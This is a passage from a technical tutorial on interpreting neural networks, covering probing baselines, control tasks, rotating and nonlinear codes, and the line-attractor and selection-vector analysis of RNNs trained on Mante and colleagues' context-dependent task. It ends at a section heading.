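Comparing a trained network with randomised copies does not always show that training improved decoding. In BERT, a language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance at every layer, but no layer differed significantly from 100 re-randomised copies. In another language model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places had an R-squared of about 0.45 on the word embeddings alone. Random later layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved decoding there.

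For an RNN, the random weights should come from the distribution used to initialize training, because their scale matters. With a gain of 0.5 instead of 1.01, the chain's trace of the first input would shrink to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size, so the slightest noise would make it undecodable and the baseline would be too easy to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activity as a baseline, but these don't help with linear decoders, because rotating the whole space doesn't change their scores.

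If a variable can be decoded just as well from an untrained network, decoding it from the trained network doesn't show that the network learned to represent it. The variable is still present in the trained network, which may well use it.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels across trials leaves the trained network unchanged but breaks the link between its states and the variable. On the trials used for fitting, a decoder trained on shuffled labels will have an R-squared of about $p/(n-1)$, which gives a quick estimate of how much of the original R-squared is overfitting. On new trials, it should score at chance. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used a control of this kind. Probes for random labels averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 in balanced accuracy, whereas probes on the same states for whether the model had been shown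 the real image reached 0.99. A score well above chance on new trials with shuffled labels would suggest a leak between fitting and test data. A score at chance supports the procedure but is little evidence about the network, since an untrained network would pass as well.

For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses "probe error reduction", which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its average error on shuffled targets. This score can be too high when the decoder overfits. In the example with 100 units and 201 trials, the error on shuffled targets was about twice the variance of the targets, so a decoder no better than guessing the average would appear to reduce the error by half. R-squared on new trials doesn't have this problem because it compares the decoder with guessing the average.

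Control tasks are a harder test than shuffled labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that read each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Unlike shuffled labels, these labels are predictable on new sentences, but only if the probe recognises the word and has memorised its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

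A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned nearly any labelling of the words. Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on parts of speech, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

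In the context-dependent task, a condition corresponds to a word. Mante and colleagues showed monkeys six motion strengths and six colour strengths in two contexts, which makes 72 conditions. If a network has 100 units, little noise, and 72 average states that are linearly independent, a linear decoder can learn any random labelling of the conditions and get it right on new trials. Testing on new trials doesn't prevent this, because every condition already appeared in the fitting data. Holding out whole conditions is better, since the decoder then has to generalise to combinations of motion, colour and context that weren't in the fitting data. The problem is less severe for a network whose states occupy only a few directions, because a linear decoder can't fit most random labellings of 72 points in a few dimensions.

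Time can play the same role. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from successive positions in a language model's written reasoning to predict which of them will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, while the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A decoder that pools all time steps of an RNN trial needs the same check if its target variable, such as accumulated evidence, tends to change as the trial goes on.

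A network can represent a variable even when selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain the information needed to predict labels even when they are assigned at random. In the example with 72 conditions, the decoder learns the random labels because the network keeps the conditions apart, so the high control score reflects a property of the network. That score does undermine the stronger claim that motion has its own code that carries over from one condition to another.

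### Codes that move

If the direction that carries a signal rotates during a trial, the signal can seem to fade or even reverse on a fixed axis. For example, two units might carry a motion signal $m$ as $m(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ growing from zero during the trial. An axis fitted at the start, $(1, 0)$, gives $m\cos\theta$. This is zero after a quarter turn and $-m$ after a half turn, so rightward motion looks like leftward motion. A decoder refitted at any of these moments would recover $m$ exactly.

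Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found something like this in the recordings from the original monkeys. Their method, model-based targeted dimensionality reduction (mTDR), describes the activity in one condition as a table $Y$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each time:

$$Y = \sum_{p} x_p\, W_p\, S_p^{\top} + \text{noise}$$

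Here $x_p$ is the value of task variable $p$, such as the motion strength in that condition. $W_p$ has $r_p$ columns, each a pattern across neurons, and the matching columns of $S_p$ give the strength of each pattern over time. When $r_p = 1$, the variable's signal stays on a single axis and only its strength changes, whereas $r_p = 2$ gives it a plane in which it can also change direction. The model also includes a term for activity that is the same in all conditions, and terms for the absolute values of motion and colour, because some neurons responded to strong stimuli of either sign.

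Aoi and colleagues added dimensions one at a time, using a criterion that weighs the improvement in fit against the number of parameters. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and in monkey A at least three. The stimulus signals first grew along a single axis, which correlated well with the axis from ordinary TDR, and then rotated into other dimensions. Motion and colour therefore seemed to fade soon after the dots appeared when measured on the TDR axis alone, but in the larger subspaces they lasted as long as the stimulus. On held-out trials from monkey A, the model could decode motion within about 150 milliseconds and colour within about 200, and the decoded values then held steady while the encoding kept rotating.

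This seems to conflict with the earlier check by Mante and colleagues, who refitted their axes at every moment and found little improvement. One possible reason is that they estimated each moment's axis separately, while mTDR fits all times together and allows each neuron its own noise level, which should make it better at detecting weak components. The rotation was clear for most variables, even compared with surrogate data that had the same averages and covariances, but it was much less consistent for colour in monkey F, whose colour signal was already hard to interpret.

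In some artificial systems, one can prove that a decoder fails even though no information has been lost. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026) gives a linear model with Gaussian noise in which a decoder fitted at one time falls to chance at others, while the Fisher information (a measure of how precisely the state determines the stored signal) stays the same. A change of coordinates restores the decoder. In the chain of Orhan and Pitkow, a fixed decoder fails in a way that is harder to notice. The first input is in unit 50 at step 50, but at step 100 that unit contains the fifty-first input, so the old decoder gives a clear reading of the wrong variable.

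Trained networks have moving codes too. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) covers more than 35,000 trained RNNs, which held a memory over a delay in one of two ways. In some, the state drifted slowly through a region of activity space, and in others it kept travelling around a closed loop, called a limit cycle. Small changes to the task, such as an extra period after the response, could change which way was more common.

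Refitting the decoder at every time step lets it follow a signal whose direction in the network's state changes during the trial, but this only shows that the signal is present. The output weights $W_{out}$ stay the same for the whole trial, so the signal can affect the output directly only if it rotates into the output direction at some point.

### Variables without a direction of their own

A linear decoder reads some codes poorly at every moment. A mild case is a ring, which Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use to distinguish intrinsic from embedding dimension. A ring's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle specifies a point on it, but its embedding dimension, the number of dimensions it takes up in activity space, is at least two, and higher if the ring is warped. Regressing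 the angle, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, on the two coordinates of a flat ring gives an R-squared of only 0.61, even though the coordinates determine the angle completely. Decoding the sine and cosine of the angle instead solves the problem.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code with no such simple fix. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of RNN with learned gates that control how much each unit updates at each step, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. They expected the final state to have a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, and in networks with 1,024 units it did. When they replaced the contents of one subspace with those from another sequence, the network produced the sequence with the corresponding change every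 time. The same procedure never worked in networks with 48 or 64 units, even though these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

The small networks used size to mark position. As the sequence came in, their gates gradually closed, so each symbol added its pattern to the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A single unit with symbols of +1 or −1 is enough to show how this works. Let its activity be

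$$h = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3$$

All eight sequences give different values of $h$, and we can recover the symbols in order. The sign of $h$ is $x_1$. After subtracting $x_1$, the sign of what remains is $x_2$, and so on. But a linear decoder that reads each symbol directly from $h$ has an R-squared of 0.76 for the first, 0.19 for the second and 0.05 for the third, even without noise. When the GRU receives its last output as its next input, it subtracts that symbol from its state, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

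In the networks with 64 units, neither a linear probe nor a more powerful one, a small neural network, could decode the whole sequence from the final state at once. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time reached 98% accuracy. To test whether the network relied on this code, the researchers changed a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol patterns, scaled for its position. This produced the intended sequence 87% of the time in the 64-unit networks, and 21% of the time without the learned scaling.

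It is unclear how often such codes occur elsewhere. With 30 symbols and nine positions, the network has to distinguish 270 pairs in only 64 dimensions, and the code suits a task that reads its memory in a fixed order. Ordinary probes could decode the sequences in networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input. The context-dependent task has far fewer variables than most of its networks have units, so there is less need to store several variables in the same dimensions. But when a small network has a lot to remember, a poor linear score does not establish that the information is gone.

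### Outputs along directions of little variance

The output of an RNN is a weighted sum of its activities, so a linear decoder with access to all units can always find it. It can disappear if the analyst first reduces the activity to its leading principal components. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, show when to expect this. They write the output as

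$$z(t) = \rho(t)\, \|w_{out}\|\, \|x(t)\|$$

where $\|w_{out}\|$ is the length of the vector of output weights, $\|x(t)\|$ is the length of the activity vector, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The task fixes $z$. If the activity has a length of 10 and the output must be 1, output weights of length 0.1 require a correlation of 1. Output weights of length 10 require a correlation of only 0.01, and then a mere ten-thousandth of the activity's squared length lies along the output direction. In principle the activity could shrink instead, but the researchers trained with noise, and very small activity would not have given stable solutions.

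They call networks of the first kind aligned and those of the second kind oblique, and could produce either by choosing the size of the output weights before training. In one task, the network had to generate a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. In an aligned network, the two leading principal components reconstructed the output with an R-squared of 0.99. In an oblique network, the same reconstruction had an R-squared of 0.005, and it took eight components to get above 0.9. Five components accounted for 90% of the oblique network's variance, so following the usual practice of keeping just enough components to explain most of the variance would have discarded part of the output.

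In the leading components of the oblique network, the state rotated the same way under both cues, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. A plot of these components could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the network ignored the cue. Schuessler and colleagues found the same dependence on output weights in five tasks, including the context-dependent one, and oblique networks trained on the same task differed from each other more than aligned ones did.

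Ridge regression can have a similar effect without explicitly selecting components. The penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the decoder's weight along a principal component of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. A decoder for an oblique output therefore needs a very small penalty and enough trials to avoid overfitting.

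A network can also hold a variable in low-variance directions that change over time. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay, and looked for weights that minimise a combination of total activity and total squared weight. When the objective mainly penalises large weights, the best network holds the number along one persistent direction, which is also the output direction. When it mainly penalises activity, the number passes through a series of directions at right angles to each other, starting small and growing until it reaches the output direction at recall. Most of the variance still lies along the output direction, but the number is in other directions during the delay. An analysis restricted to leading components could easily find the memory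 at recall and miss it during the delay. Networks that use this moving memory are sensitive to noise, and gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the persistent solution, so standard training may make this problem rarer than it would be in a brain under pressure to save energy.

### Counting the units a readout needs

R-squared from the full population hides the difference between a variable that dominates the activity and one that a decoder can extract only by cancelling everything else. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, propose a measure that brings it out. They divide the variable into $P$ levels and collect the states that occur at each. A readout $w$ is good enough if $|w \cdot x - y| \le \varepsilon$ for every state $x$ at a level with value $y$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept. They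 then project the activity onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The smallest number that still allows a good enough readout at least half the time is $N_{crit}$, and the regression capacity is

$$\alpha_{reg} = \frac{P}{N_{crit}}$$

$N_{crit}$ can be interpreted as the number of neurons a downstream reader would need to decode the variable to the chosen accuracy. In recordings from monkeys looking at objects, it was lower in visual area V4 than in the raw pixels, and lower still in inferior temporal cortex, for the object's size and its horizontal and vertical position. Ordinary decoding scores had already shown the same ordering.

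In their theory, capacity also falls when the states at a single level of a variable are more spread out, or spread along more dimensions. In the context-dependent task, states with the same motion strength still differ in colour, context and choice, and the readout uses roughly one dimension to cancel each large difference of this kind. Capacity should be especially low for an oblique output because its signal is weak. The readout therefore needs large weights, which also amplify all the other activity that it has to cancel.

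The measure needs baselines as much as R-squared does. Slatton and colleagues derive a capacity of 1 for unrelated points at zero tolerance, because with at least as many dimensions as points, some readout fits any labels perfectly, including random ones. Their monkey data had five levels with 15 states each, so $N_{crit}$ could not have exceeded 75 even for a variable that the neurons did not carry. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how far $N_{crit}$ can fall below 75 by chance alone.

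## What did task axes show in networks that switch between two inputs?

Mante and colleagues devised TDR to test an idea about attention which many neuroscientists held, that the brain filters out irrelevant information early. On this view, when colour doesn't matter, signals from prefrontal cortex weaken visual areas' responses to it, so little colour information reaches the neurons that turn evidence into a choice. The signal along a colour axis fitted to those neurons should then be much weaker on motion trials than on colour trials.

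Two macaques did the task. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials and monkey F completed 123,550. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated the context. The dots disappeared, and after a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds the monkey looked at one of two targets to report its choice. Both animals' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the irrelevant one. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units (electrode signals that combine the spikes of several neighbouring cells) in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements.

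### Four properties of the trajectories

Mante and colleagues tracked the average state on correct trials along the axes for choice, motion, colour and context, in steps of 50 milliseconds. While the dots were on, the state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices, and it held its position after the dots disappeared. We would expect this of a population that accumulates evidence.

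The path curved, because motion pushed the state out along the motion axis and colour pushed it out along the colour axis. Stronger evidence produced a wider arc, and evidence for the other choice produced an arc in the opposite direction. By the time the dots disappeared, the state was back near the choice axis. The researchers therefore interpreted position along the motion and colour axes as momentary evidence, meaning the evidence currently in the stimulus, and position along the choice axis as the running total. Error trials fit this interpretation. When a monkey got a weak stimulus wrong, the momentary evidence weakly favoured the target it chose, as if noise in the sensory signal had caused some of the mistakes.

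The directions of the axes hardly depended on the context. Axes fitted only to the motion trials spanned largely the same subspace as axes fitted only to the colour trials, and an input moved the state by a comparable amount whether or not it was relevant. The context did shift the trajectories along the context axis, but their shapes were similar in both contexts.

The irrelevant input could still be decoded from prefrontal cortex. It was somewhat weaker than the relevant input, but not by enough to explain why it had so little effect on choices. In monkey A, the strongest irrelevant motion moved the state further along the motion axis than relevant motion of intermediate strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the relevant motion had a large one. Colour gave the same result. The size of a signal along its task axis was a poor guide to its influence on the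 choice. Monkey F showed the same pattern for motion, but its colour signal was ambiguous.

### What the trajectories count against

In the recordings, the state did not move straight along the choice axis on motion trials, and motion still affected the state on colour trials. These results contradict the idea that visual areas filter out irrelevant motion and that relevant motion drives the choice neurons directly. Mante and colleagues also recorded from monkey A's middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, and found no consistent change in firing rates with context.

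Selection could also depend on the angle between the motion input and the choice axis. Either the input's direction or the choice axis could change with context, so that the two overlap when motion is relevant and are at right angles when it is irrelevant. Both mechanisms conflict with the observation that the axes stay fixed. The researchers also simulated populations that used each of these mechanisms or early filtering, and applied TDR to them. The resulting trajectories differed from the monkeys', so TDR could have detected these mechanisms in their simple forms.

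More subtle forms of context-dependent input are harder to rule out. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted the same recordings with a model in which only the inputs change with context. It reproduced the projected trajectories as well as a model in which only the recurrent dynamics change.

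If the axes are as stable as they appear, the same motion input moves the network's state along the choice axis in one context but not in the other. The axes describe this difference, but explaining it requires the rule by which each state leads to the next.

### The trained network

Mante and colleagues therefore trained an RNN, because they could inspect its connections but not the monkeys'. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later analysis of this network, reports that it had 100 units. Every unit received the two noisy sensory inputs and the two cue inputs. Training adjusted the weights until the output at the end of the stimulus was +1 or −1, whichever was correct for the relevant input. The researchers did not fit the network to the recordings.

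The task relies heavily on the recurrent connections. Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks on it, each with 100 units and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Without recurrent connections, a unit would lose more than 99% of an input within 50 milliseconds, far too quickly to add up evidence over the 750 milliseconds for which the monkeys saw the dots.

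Mante and colleagues set the noise in their network's inputs so that it would use the relevant input about as accurately as the monkeys did. On 14,400 simulated trials it did so, and the irrelevant input had no effect on its output. The network's trajectories also had the four properties found in the monkeys.

This agreement is less impressive for the irrelevant input than for the rest. The cue could not weaken a sensory input before it entered the network, so irrelevant motion always arrived at full strength. The recurrent connections could still have suppressed it afterwards, as Langdon and Engel later reported for their own networks.

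In one clear mismatch, the monkeys' motion and colour signals returned to the choice axis before the dots disappeared, whereas the network's lasted as long as its inputs. Mante and colleagues suggested that the inputs to prefrontal cortex weaken once the animal has decided. But Aoi and colleagues later found rotating signals in the same recordings, so part of the mismatch may come from using fixed axes.

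### Finding slow points

Projecting the network's activity onto task axes did not reveal how it selects an input. The mechanism came from a second step, using a method that Sussillo and Barak (2013) set out in *Opening the Black Box*. It starts from the network's equation of motion and looks for places in activity space where the state would hardly move if left alone. With the time constant set to 1, and with $x$ for the units' internal states, the equation is

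$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) = -x + W f(x) + W_{in} u + b$$

At a fixed point, $F(x)$ is zero and the state stays where it is. To find such points, one minimises

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, |F(x)|^2$$

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at fixed points and small at slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter during a trial. A computer repeats the minimisation from many starting states, usually taken from trajectories that the network follows while doing the task. The analyst also has to decide which inputs to hold on, because the inputs are part of $F$. For the context-dependent task, Mante and colleagues kept the cue on and set both sensory inputs to zero.

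Running the network until it stops finds only the stable fixed points. Minimising $q$ also finds saddle points, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along one or a few. Sussillo and Barak illustrate the use of saddle points with a 1,000-unit network that remembers three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction.

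To test whether the network used a saddle to switch between memories, the researchers varied the size of an input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory. They found no obvious use for two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions. So a fixed point may exist without contributing to the task, and it takes something like the pulse experiment to find out whether it contributes.

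### Linearising the dynamics

Near a slow point $x^*$, we can replace the nonlinear network with a linear one. Let $d$ be a small displacement from $x^*$. Then

$$F(x^* + d) \approx F(x^*) + A d, \qquad A = -I + W D$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of $f$ for each unit at $x^*$. The matrix $A$, called the Jacobian, therefore combines the trained weights with how responsive each unit is at that point. The approximation is useful where $Ad$ is larger than both the leftover drift $F(x^*)$ and the curvature terms that it leaves out. At a fixed point there is no drift, so this always holds close enough to the point, provided $Ad$ isn't zero. Around a slow point it can hold in a ring, where $d$ is large enough for $Ad$ to exceed the drift but small enough for the curvature not to matter.

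A right eigenvector $\rho$ of $A$ satisfies $A\rho = \lambda\rho$, so a displacement along $\rho$ keeps its direction while it grows or shrinks at the rate $\lambda$. The displacement disappears quickly if $\lambda$ is strongly negative and lasts if $\lambda$ is near zero.

Mante and colleagues found that their network had many slow points in each context, arranged roughly in a line. The lines for the two contexts were separated along the context axis, and the cue determined which one existed at a given time. At each slow point, one eigenvalue was close to zero and all the others were strongly negative. The right eigenvector for the near-zero eigenvalue pointed towards the neighbouring slow points. The state therefore returned quickly if pushed off the line, but stayed in its new position if moved along it. The network used this line of nearly stable states, called a line attractor, to store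 the running total of the evidence. Each line ended in two stable fixed points, one for each choice.

The line attractor explains how the network remembers evidence, but not how it selects it. For that we need the left eigenvector $s$ with the same near-zero eigenvalue. It is easiest to see what $s$ does in discrete time steps. Let $M = I + \Delta t\, A$ be the matrix that updates the displacement at each step, so that an eigenvalue of 0 for $A$ becomes an eigenvalue of 1 for $M$. If an input adds $i_t$ to the state, then

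$$d_{t+1} = M d_t + i_t, \qquad s^{\top} M = s^{\top}$$

and multiplying the first equation by $s^{\top}$ gives

$$s \cdot d_{t+1} = s \cdot d_t + s \cdot i_t$$

The recurrent dynamics leave $s \cdot d$ unchanged, so only inputs can alter it. Once the other components have decayed, the displacement is $c\rho$ for some number $c$. If we scale $s$ so that $s \cdot \rho = 1$, then $c$ equals $s \cdot d$, which is the sum of $s \cdot i_t$ over all the inputs so far. Each input therefore eventually moves the state along the line attractor by $s \cdot i_t$. Mante and colleagues call $s$ the selection vector. An input orthogonal to $s$ has no lasting effect, however far it moves the state at first.

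### An example with two coordinates

Take a system whose state has just two coordinates, choice and motion. In context A, where motion is relevant, and in context B, where it isn't, the update matrices are

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A pulse of motion sets the state to $(0, 1)$. The network receives no further input, and each step multiplies the state by the matrix.

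| Steps after the pulse | Motion, both contexts | Choice, context A | Choice, context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The motion coordinate has the same values in both contexts, so a decoder can use the same weights in each to recover the pulse's strength perfectly at any step. The choice coordinate shows that the system integrated the motion in context A and did not integrate it in context B, but the system's behaviour also shows this. The upper right entry of the matrix causes the difference, because it determines how much of the motion coordinate passes into choice at each step. This entry is 0.5 in context A and 0 in context B, and even a perfectly accurate motion readout does not reveal it.

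Both contexts have the same line attractor, since both matrices leave $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but their selection vectors differ. In context A the selection vector is $(1, 1)$, because the sum of choice and motion stays at 1 (0 + 1, then 0.5 + 0.5, then 0.75 + 0.25). In context B it is $(1, 0)$. The dot product of each with the pulse $(0, 1)$ is 1 in context A and 0 in context B, which are the final values of choice in the table.

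A small change makes the example behave more like the trained network. The pulse now pushes both coordinates, to $(1, 1)$, and the upper right entry in context B becomes −0.5. The motion coordinate still runs 1, 0.5, 0.25 in both contexts, and choice starts at 1 in both. In context A, choice then rises to 1.5, 1.75 and eventually 2. In context B, it falls to 0.5, 0.25 and eventually 0. The selection vector in context B is now $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to the pulse. Someone who looked only at the first time step would conclude that motion affects choice equally in both contexts.

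Mante and colleagues saw this pattern when they started their network at its slow points and gave it one-millisecond pulses of motion or colour input. A motion pulse moved the state about equally far along the line attractor in both contexts. In the motion context, the state then moved further in the same direction, while in the colour context it moved back, undoing the initial shift. The reverse happened after colour pulses. At every slow point along the two lines, the selection vector pointed largely along the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one.

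If $A$ were symmetric, $s$ and $\rho$ would point the same way, and the choice direction alone would determine which inputs the network integrates. But there is no reason to expect training to produce symmetric weights. In this network, $s$ and $\rho$ differed enough that an input's projection onto the line attractor did not predict how much of it the network integrated.

### How the cue changes the selection vector

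The cue can alter the slopes $D$ in $A = -I + WD$ by moving the state to another part of activity space, although $W$ is fixed after training. For a hyperbolic tangent unit, the slope is 1 when the internal state is 0 and only about 0.07 when it is 2. A cue that pushes a unit from 0 to 2 therefore reduces the effect of small changes in that unit on all its targets about fourteenfold. Across 100 units, these slope changes can weaken some routes from the motion input to the line attractor and leave others intact. The entry that differs between $M_A$ and $M_B$ summarizes such routes and does not correspond to a single synapse that the cue switches off.

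The separation along the context axis lets the network respond differently to the same push in each context, a function that the trajectories alone did not reveal.

### What regression recovered

Mante and colleagues knew the network's weights, so they could check which of its directions TDR would find. The choice vector from the regression closely matched the line attractor in both contexts. The context vector closely matched the difference between the two sets of cue input weights.

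The motion vector depended on which trials the regression used. When it was fitted to colour trials, in which the network ignored motion, the vector nearly matched the motion input weights. When it was fitted to motion trials, the vector tilted strongly towards the choice axis, because the network was accumulating motion evidence along that axis. Fitting to all trials gave the average of the two vectors. The colour vector behaved in the same way, so regression estimated an input's weights most accurately when the network was not using that input.

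The first version of the two-coordinate example shows why. Two steps after a pulse of strength $m$, the state is $(0.75m, 0.25m)$ in context A and $(0, 0.25m)$ in context B. Regressing each coordinate on $m$ gives an encoding axis that points mostly along choice in context A and entirely along motion in context B. The tilt toward choice in context A is a sign that the network integrates motion, but many different matrices could produce it. Removing the choice component from the motion axis, as Mante and colleagues did in their main analysis, removes even this sign.

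None of the regression vectors was an estimate of the selection vector. Regression in the decoding direction could find it in principle. We could push the two-coordinate system to many different states and, separately for each context, fit a prediction of the final value of choice from the state just after each push. The weights would be $(1, 1)$ in context A and $(1, 0)$ in context B, which are the two selection vectors. Ordinary trials are less suitable because the motion strength is constant during each trial. The current motion signal then also predicts the evidence still to come, so its weight in context A would be too large. In a network with 100 units, such a decoder could determine only the part of the selection vector that lies along directions in which the states vary.

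### How far the linear picture holds

The line attractor partly reflects how the network was trained. Mante and colleagues trained two more networks with the same architecture. The first received an extra input that signals urgency and makes the state drift towards one of the choices, as the monkeys' activity tended to do. It had a single stable fixed point in each context, and its slow points formed a curve along which the state drifted noticeably. The second was trained only on strong inputs without internal noise, so it didn't need to accumulate evidence for long. It had a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and the state moved quickly from there to one of two stable fixed points. In all three networks, though, the selection vector determined which input moved the state along the slow direction. Selection therefore seems to depend less on how the network was trained than the line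 attractor does, although the evidence comes from only three networks.

Sussillo and Barak used another task to test how well the linear systems reproduce the full network. They trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, then replaced it at each moment with the linear system for the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and shifted the previous pulse into its new role with an error of 0.074. They noted that their tasks were deliberately simple and that the method might not work as well on harder ones.

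With this method, the analyst must also choose which slow point to use for a given state, and small errors add up as the linear systems are run forward. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, deal with both problems by training the linear approximation together with the RNN. An auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs a point $e$ to linearise around. The linear approximation then updates its own state using the RNN's Jacobian at $e$. The training adds two penalties to the usual task errors. The first is for any movement of the RNN at $e$, which pushes $e$ towards a fixed or slow point. The second is for any difference between the RNN's state and that of the linear approximation.

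They applied this method to an RNN with 128 units, trained on a version of the context-dependent task in which it had to output the running sum of one of two noisy inputs. The results agreed with the 2013 analysis. Each context had its own line attractor, with one eigenvalue of 1 and all other modes decaying rapidly. The selection vectors pointed along the relevant input and were nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. The linear system had a smaller error when run for whole trials than the older method had when restarted from the true state at every step.

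Training the two systems together gives this accuracy, but it can also change the network under study. On the three-bit memory task, Smith and colleagues found that joint training produced a different arrangement of fixed points from ordinary training. It made little difference on the context-dependent task, so the added penalties alone do not explain the agreement with the earlier mechanism there.

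*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* disputes that linearising around points that aren't fixed is valid, and the cutoff for calling a point slow is also subjective. Instead of the line attractor, the paper fits a curve that nearby states quickly converge to, and a polynomial for the speed along it. With the sensory inputs off, the state moves slowly along this curve towards a stable fixed point, which the paper says explains the row of slow points found in 2013. With the inputs on, the curve has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. The relevant input shifts the unstable point so that the starting state is on the side of the correct choice.

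On this account, a steady input reshapes the dynamics for as long as it lasts. At a relevant input of 0.036, the projection of the input onto the curve points towards the wrong choice, although the network still reaches the right one. This result alone is compatible with the 2013 account, in which the projection onto the line attractor doesn't determine the choice either. But the selection vector describes small displacements around slow points found with the sensory inputs off, so it can only approximate the effect of inputs that stay on and move the fixed points.

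## How can the task-relevant subspace be found from the weights?

Mante and colleagues used regression to find the choice and input directions of their network, but regression didn't give them the selection vector, which they had to compute from the weights at each slow point. In a low-rank network, whose weight matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices, we can write the selection vector directly and see why regression misses it. Most trained networks aren't low-rank, so we need a way to find the part of their weight matrix that the task depends on.

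### One pattern of feedback

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic start from the simplest structured weight matrix, which has rank one:

$$W = \frac{m\, n^{\top}}{N}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are lists with one entry per unit. The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is $m_i n_j / N$, so $n_j$ sets how strongly unit $j$ sends and $m_i$ sets how strongly unit $i$ receives. Let $I$ list the strengths with which one external input $u(t)$ drives the units. With the time constant set to 1, the internal states $x$ obey

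$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + m\,\kappa + I\,u(t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{n \cdot f(x)}{N}$$

The whole recurrent drive has collapsed into one number, $\kappa$, multiplied by the fixed pattern $m$. Only two things push the state, and they push along $m$ and along $I$. Any other component of $x$ decays, so a network that starts from rest always has

$$x(t) = k(t)\, m + v(t)\, I, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = -k + \kappa, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -v + u$$

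The network's state stays in the plane spanned by $m$ and $I$, however many units the network has. This holds for any nonlinearity $f$, although the outputs $f(x)$ then lie on a curved surface. The vector $n$ appears only inside $\kappa$, so it sets how strongly the current state feeds back along $m$ but adds no direction to the activity.

If the units are hyperbolic tangents with states near zero, $f(x)$ is close to $x$, and we can work out $\kappa$ explicitly:

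$$\frac{dk}{dt} = (a-1)\,k + b\,v, \qquad a = \frac{n \cdot m}{N}, \qquad b = \frac{n \cdot I}{N}$$

When $a$ is 1, $k$ does not decay and equals $b$ times the running total of the input. The direction $m$ is then a line attractor. A unit pulse of input eventually moves the state along $m$ by $b$, so the selection vector is $n/N$.

### What regression cannot recover

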